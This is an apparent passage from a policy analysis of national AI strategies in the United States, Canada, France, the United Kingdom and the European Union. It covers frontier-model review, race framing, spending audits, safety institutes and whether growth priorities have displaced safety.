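By June the administration had become more worried about the most capable models. In an order of 2 June, it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents this as a sharp change. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the order as mainly about cybersecurity, with more enforcement against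 cybercrime alongside the new framework.

According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), companies can decline the review, and the government gains no power to approve or block a launch. Biden's order did not grant that power either, but it made reporting compulsory. The new arrangement could give officials earlier access to models if every leading developer cooperates.

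In September the White House announced an accord with the industry. The vice president stressed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An order signed the same day replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Recent federal documents may therefore use the new term for ordinary software.

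### Is it a race?

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win. The administration uses this framing in the Action Plan's introduction, which compares AI to the space race and argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. The National Security Strategy goes further and states that AI "will decide the future of military power". CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, which quotes this line, argues for restraint.

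This view has some merit. Countries that build on American chips and models may find it costly to switch later. A lead of a few months could also become decisive if advanced AI greatly speeds up AI research, because the leader would then pull further ahead. It is uncertain whether AI will have that effect, and if it doesn't, such a short lead is worth much less.

The original criticism concerns safety. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that talk of a race is dangerous even without an actual race, because it makes cooperation harder and may start one. An actual race, they argued, gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict. They suggested presenting AI as a shared project with shared benefits.

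American policy partly supports their argument. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, cite how quickly Trump rescinded Biden's reporting requirements and then told officials to change policies that might slow AI development. But the administration also uses the race as a reason for testing. It argues that because the United States leads, the dangers of American models show what its adversaries will soon have. Race framing seems to have narrowed the government's idea of safety to national security, but not eliminated it.

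Other critics accept that there is a race but disagree about what counts as winning it. RAND calls it a "diffusion marathon" and criticises national security officials and analysts who expect a country to win within a few years by reaching AGI first. CNAS (2025) made a similar argument two days before the Action Plan came out. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races with China, including one to bring AI into national security agencies and another to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses.

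The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment because its government treats AI as infrastructure for factories, ports and hospitals. This seems to conflict with Ding's evidence of slow adoption by Chinese firms, although much of his data is old.

These papers disagree with the Action Plan less than their titles imply. The administration wrote that the main bottleneck was slow adoption, particularly in large organisations, and not necessarily a lack of better models. Calling AI development a marathon still presents it as a race, so the change of metaphor does little to answer Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection to that framing.

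Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives them a better answer. He measures a country's success by its net benefits, meaning its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex technologies will keep producing accidents however carefully people run them. A country that copes well with accidents could then overtake one that developed the technology first. Jackson's four scenarios illustrate, but do not forecast, how even a modest advantage in resilience might add up over time. His argument also gives governments a selfish reason to invest in safety, which may persuade officials who distrust appeals to cooperation.

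Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, accept that the Action Plan sets out useful short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages in AI. But they see relatively little attention to a comprehensive strategy that would prepare the whole country for a change on the scale of an industrial revolution and for the possible arrival of AGI. They offer six model strategies and some steps that would make sense under any of them.

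The United States and China held a first round of formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and returned to the subject in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control.

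## Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Canada, France and the United Kingdom started with strong AI research but far less money than the United States or China. Their governments have mostly tried to keep researchers at home, turn their work into companies and bring it into everyday use. The European Union has the added difficulty that its member states control most of the budgets and ministries its plans depend on.

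### Canada

The Canadian government launched its first strategy in the 2017 budget and chose CIFAR, a research organisation outside the civil service, to run it. The strategy had a narrow goal of keeping AI researchers in Canada, where Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton had done pioneering work, as foreign companies were recruiting heavily in their field. CIFAR paid for research posts at three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. These posts have supported more than 150 researchers, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Coordination was fairly easy because a single organisation ran the strategy and had one main task.

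A second phase, launched in 2022, kept the research posts but put more effort into commercial use. The institutes were to help companies apply their research, and the Global Innovation Clusters, partly government-funded groups of companies and researchers, were to turn it into products. The government had good reason to worry about commercial use, as nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up with their headquarters abroad and only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025.

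The 2026 strategy, "AI for All", builds on the 2017 one rather than replacing it, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Its main target is for 60% of businesses to have adopted AI by 2034.

That would take an average rise of more than five percentage points a year, but businesses' plans for the year to mid-2026 implied a rise of 2.5 points. The target may be easier to meet than it looks, because the 12% counts firms that use AI to produce goods or services, while the target counts firms that "will have adopted AI tools", which might include a firm with a few chatbot subscriptions.

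*Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Global Government Forum, 2026) puts the promised spending at more than C$2 billion and notes that some of the measures are not new. The largest commitments are C$700 million to give smaller companies cheaper computing power, C$500 million for regional adoption programmes and C$500 million for a fund that can buy stakes in Canadian AI firms. The government also hopes for tens of billions in data-centre investment, but this depends on private partners with whom it was still finalising agreements.

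Canada now has a minister for AI, Evan Solomon, but most of the strategy's actions begin with "Canada will" and name no department. That will make it harder to tell who failed to act than under the American Action Plan. The provinces run the schools, which limits what Solomon can do about AI education.

The strategy adds C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI. The institute is meant to track emerging risks and evaluate models openly. A programme to help artists and other creators use AI also gets C$50 million.

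The safety plans lack detail. None of the actions in the safety chapter has a deadline, and the government doesn't state which models the institute will evaluate, whether developers must cooperate or what would happen if a model did badly. It promises new laws on privacy and online safety, but none on developing the most advanced models.

The Canadian government argues that adoption depends on safety because people won't use technology they consider dangerous. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems in one international survey. The government also expects AI to change faster than any strategy can anticipate and has promised to keep updating the plan. Rapid change is a fair reason for the plan to omit technical details, but a weaker reason to omit dates.

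### France

The mathematician Cédric Villani delivered a report on AI policy in March 2018, and President Emmanuel Macron announced a national strategy the same month. The strategy was to cover research and training, open data, help for the industries that AI would change most, and ethics.

France is unusual in having a thorough public audit of how its strategy was carried out. The Cour des comptes (2025), the national auditor, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* that the first phase had concentrated on research and set aside most other aims. About a third of Villani's recommendations remained largely unimplemented in 2025.

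In November 2021 the government announced a second phase, which came to focus on spreading AI through the economy. The auditors report separately how much state money the government planned to spend, how much it committed to particular projects and how much it paid out.

| Phase | Planned | Committed | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | €1.53 billion | €1.27 billion | Not reliably tracked |
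| 2023–2025 | €1.5 billion, later cut to €1.06 billion | €830 million by June 2025 | €289 million by June 2025 |

By the middle of the second phase's last year, the French state had paid out only 27% of an already reduced budget. The largest programme, for university clusters in AI, received its first commitment of money three years after it was announced. Including AI projects in other parts of the France 2030 investment plan, commitments totalled €3.4 billion by the end of 2024.

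The spending also did not match the goal. Only 1% of the second-phase budget went to helping companies adopt AI, through the IA Booster scheme. It gave about 700 firms individual assessments of where AI could help them. The government had designed the phase before ChatGPT appeared, and later moved money towards French developers of generative AI. It expected this to do more for the economy than advising firms one at a time.

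In the French government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the prime minister credited the second phase with enabling AI to spread through the economy. The auditors concluded that the hoped-for acceleration had not happened.

Coordination was part of the problem. More than twenty bodies had a direct role in the first phase. The national coordinator moved from the prime minister's services to the economy ministry in 2020, with a staff of little more than one deputy. Investments above €15 million need the prime minister's approval, which takes several months. The auditors want a new general secretariat under the prime minister, with its own budget and authority over the other bodies.

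They judge research and start-ups more favourably. France had more than 1,000 AI start-ups in 2025, twice as many as in 2021, and they raised nearly €2 billion in 2024. France also rose from 13th to 5th in the Global AI Index within a year, although a jump that large may partly reflect how the index works.

The French-backed BigScience project shows where the approach fell short. It produced a language model, Bloom, that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, but nobody brought together the companies and money to turn it into a product like ChatGPT.

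In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a French deputy has asked the government to report on each target in both phases of the national AI strategy. One target for 2025 was a 10–15% share of the world market for embedded AI, which runs inside devices such as cars.

A commission led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, gave Macron new recommendations in March 2024. The commission did not set out to evaluate the earlier phases, and the government launched a third phase in February 2025 without a thorough evaluation of them.

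It did so around the Paris AI Action Summit, which France chaired with India. Macron used the summit to promote €109 billion of private investment in French AI, mostly for data centres. That is about 50 times what the state had committed over the first two phases, but companies can delay or cancel such pledges. The auditors found that the public money announced for the third phase was well below that of the first two.

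About sixty countries signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security, so its refusal is poor evidence that Britain had lost interest in safety.

France had created its own safety institute, INESIA, shortly before the summit. INESIA is a partnership between existing bodies rather than a new organisation, and its members include the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. The government set aside €36 million for work on evaluating and securing AI models. By June 2025 it had committed none of it and had not chosen an agency to manage the money.

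### The United Kingdom

British AI policy took shape with a 2017 review of the industry by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti. The AI Sector Deal, worth nearly £1 billion, followed in April 2018. It was an agreement between the government and the AI sector, so the figure should not be read as government spending alone. The University of Birmingham traces the later national strategy to the Hall-Pesenti review.

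The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) was a ten-year plan to make the country an "AI superpower". Its three goals were to increase the number of discoveries made and commercialised in the UK, maximise economic growth from AI, and create the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation" system for governing it. The government's Office for AI worked on the plan, with advice from a council of outside experts.

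People worried about AI risk know the strategy best for a sentence in which the government said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals conflict with human interests. Few governments had included a similar statement in a national strategy.

Most of the actions that accompanied the sentence involved studying the risks. Within six months, the government was to set up teams to scan for developments relevant to AI safety. In the longer term, it would work with defence officials and leading researchers to understand how the public sector could "mitigate catastrophic risks". The Office for AI was to coordinate a cross-government assessment of long-term risks, including whether officials had enough technical expertise. None of these actions placed a duty on AI developers.

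A much larger effort began in November 2023, when the government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and set up the AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced models. It's hard to know how much the 2021 sentence contributed. It may have helped by making the subject respectable among officials, but the release of ChatGPT in between seems a more likely cause.

The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gave it £240 million in that year's spending review. By January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models, according to the UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). But no British law requires developers to submit their models for testing.

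The UK's original AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, was mainly about growth. The government accepted 50 recommendations on computing power, data, skills, public services and support for British AI companies. It has promised £2 billion for computing power and up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that invests in British firms.

The UK has also designated five "AI Growth Zones", where data centres get help with planning permission and electricity. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) infographic reports £68 billion in investment pledged since January 2025. The French €109 billion is also a total of pledges.

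After a year, the government reported that it had met 38 of its 50 commitments. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded this "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

The score measures completed actions, which are not always results. For example, the Sovereign AI Unit existed by January 2026, but the government still listed deploying its funds as a task for the year ahead. Other achievements are easier to verify, such as the use of AI to assist with what is now a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service.

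Compute capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs between 2024 and 2025 (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second). Much of the increase came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that the previous government had announced in 2023. The target for 2030 is 420 exaFLOPs, so about 95% of the planned increase is still to come.

In November 2026, Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, called for countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement, and will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

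This is closer to the 2021 sentence than to the growth plan, and a committee led by the prime minister is more likely to get other departments to act than the Office for AI was. But Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*).

### The European Union

The European Commission set out its approach to AI in a communication in April 2018. That December it published a Coordinated Plan, which encouraged every member state to adopt a national strategy and invest more. The Commission could offer funding and compare progress, but it could not make a national government spend money or reorganise its ministries.

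In 2024 the European Court of Auditors examined how well this had worked. According to a summary by France's Cour des comptes, the report criticised poor coordination between the Commission and member states, weak monitoring of investment results, and too little private co-funding. The Cour des comptes found similar faults in France, along with a habit of pursuing European grants that could fragment a national strategy.

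In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, which set a target of €200 billion in combined public and private investment. This includes a new €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. The AI Continent Action Plan followed in April and covers computing, data, skills, adoption and simpler regulation. In October the Commission added the Apply AI Strategy, which promotes the use of AI in important industries and smaller firms, and a separate strategy for AI in science.

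Progress in 2026 depends partly on projects already under way. One of these is Alice Recoque, a French supercomputer that the EU's supercomputing programme is helping to fund and that is due for completion by the end of the year. Much of the rest will have to wait. The French auditors warned that the announcements depend on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

None of these plans places binding safety duties on AI developers, but the AI Act, which became law in 2024, does. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and from August 2026 the act allows the Commission to fine developers that break them.

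The plans could still affect safety indirectly by simplifying regulation, which is one of the AI Continent plan's five themes. The Commission and member states want to lighten the rules because they fear that Europe will fall behind less regulated markets. Narrowing the tests for advanced models could weaken protection a lot, though removing duplicate paperwork would do little harm.

### Has growth displaced safety?

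Democracies' AI plans may seem to have moved from safety towards growth. The Bletchley summit was about the dangers of advanced AI, while trustworthy AI was only one of five themes at the Paris summit, alongside subjects such as innovation and the future of work. Britain also produced a growth plan soon after creating a safety institute.

The claim that safety policy has been displaced is less convincing over a longer period. Canada's 2017 strategy, France's 2018 strategy and Britain's Sector Deal were mainly about research and industry, so there was little safety policy to displace. None of these countries had a government AI safety institute before November 2023. Britain gave its institute £240 million in the year it launched its growth plan.

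But the amounts differ greatly. Canada's new money for its institute is at most 2.5% of the strategy's spending, and the French allocation was about 3% of the second-phase budget. The British sum equals 12% of what the government promised for compute alone. These percentages have different bases, but Britain takes this work more seriously than the other two.

The governments' reasons for funding safety may matter more in the long run. Canada presents safety as a way to win trust and speed up adoption, and the British government calls safe AI "a precondition for growth". This reasoning gives economic ministries a reason to pay for safety work, and it works well for harms that users notice, such as fraud or bad medical advice. It works less well for the loss of control over advanced systems, because people might adopt such a system until shortly before it failed. Governments that want to prevent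 loss of control would need to fund safety work even if it did nothing for adoption.
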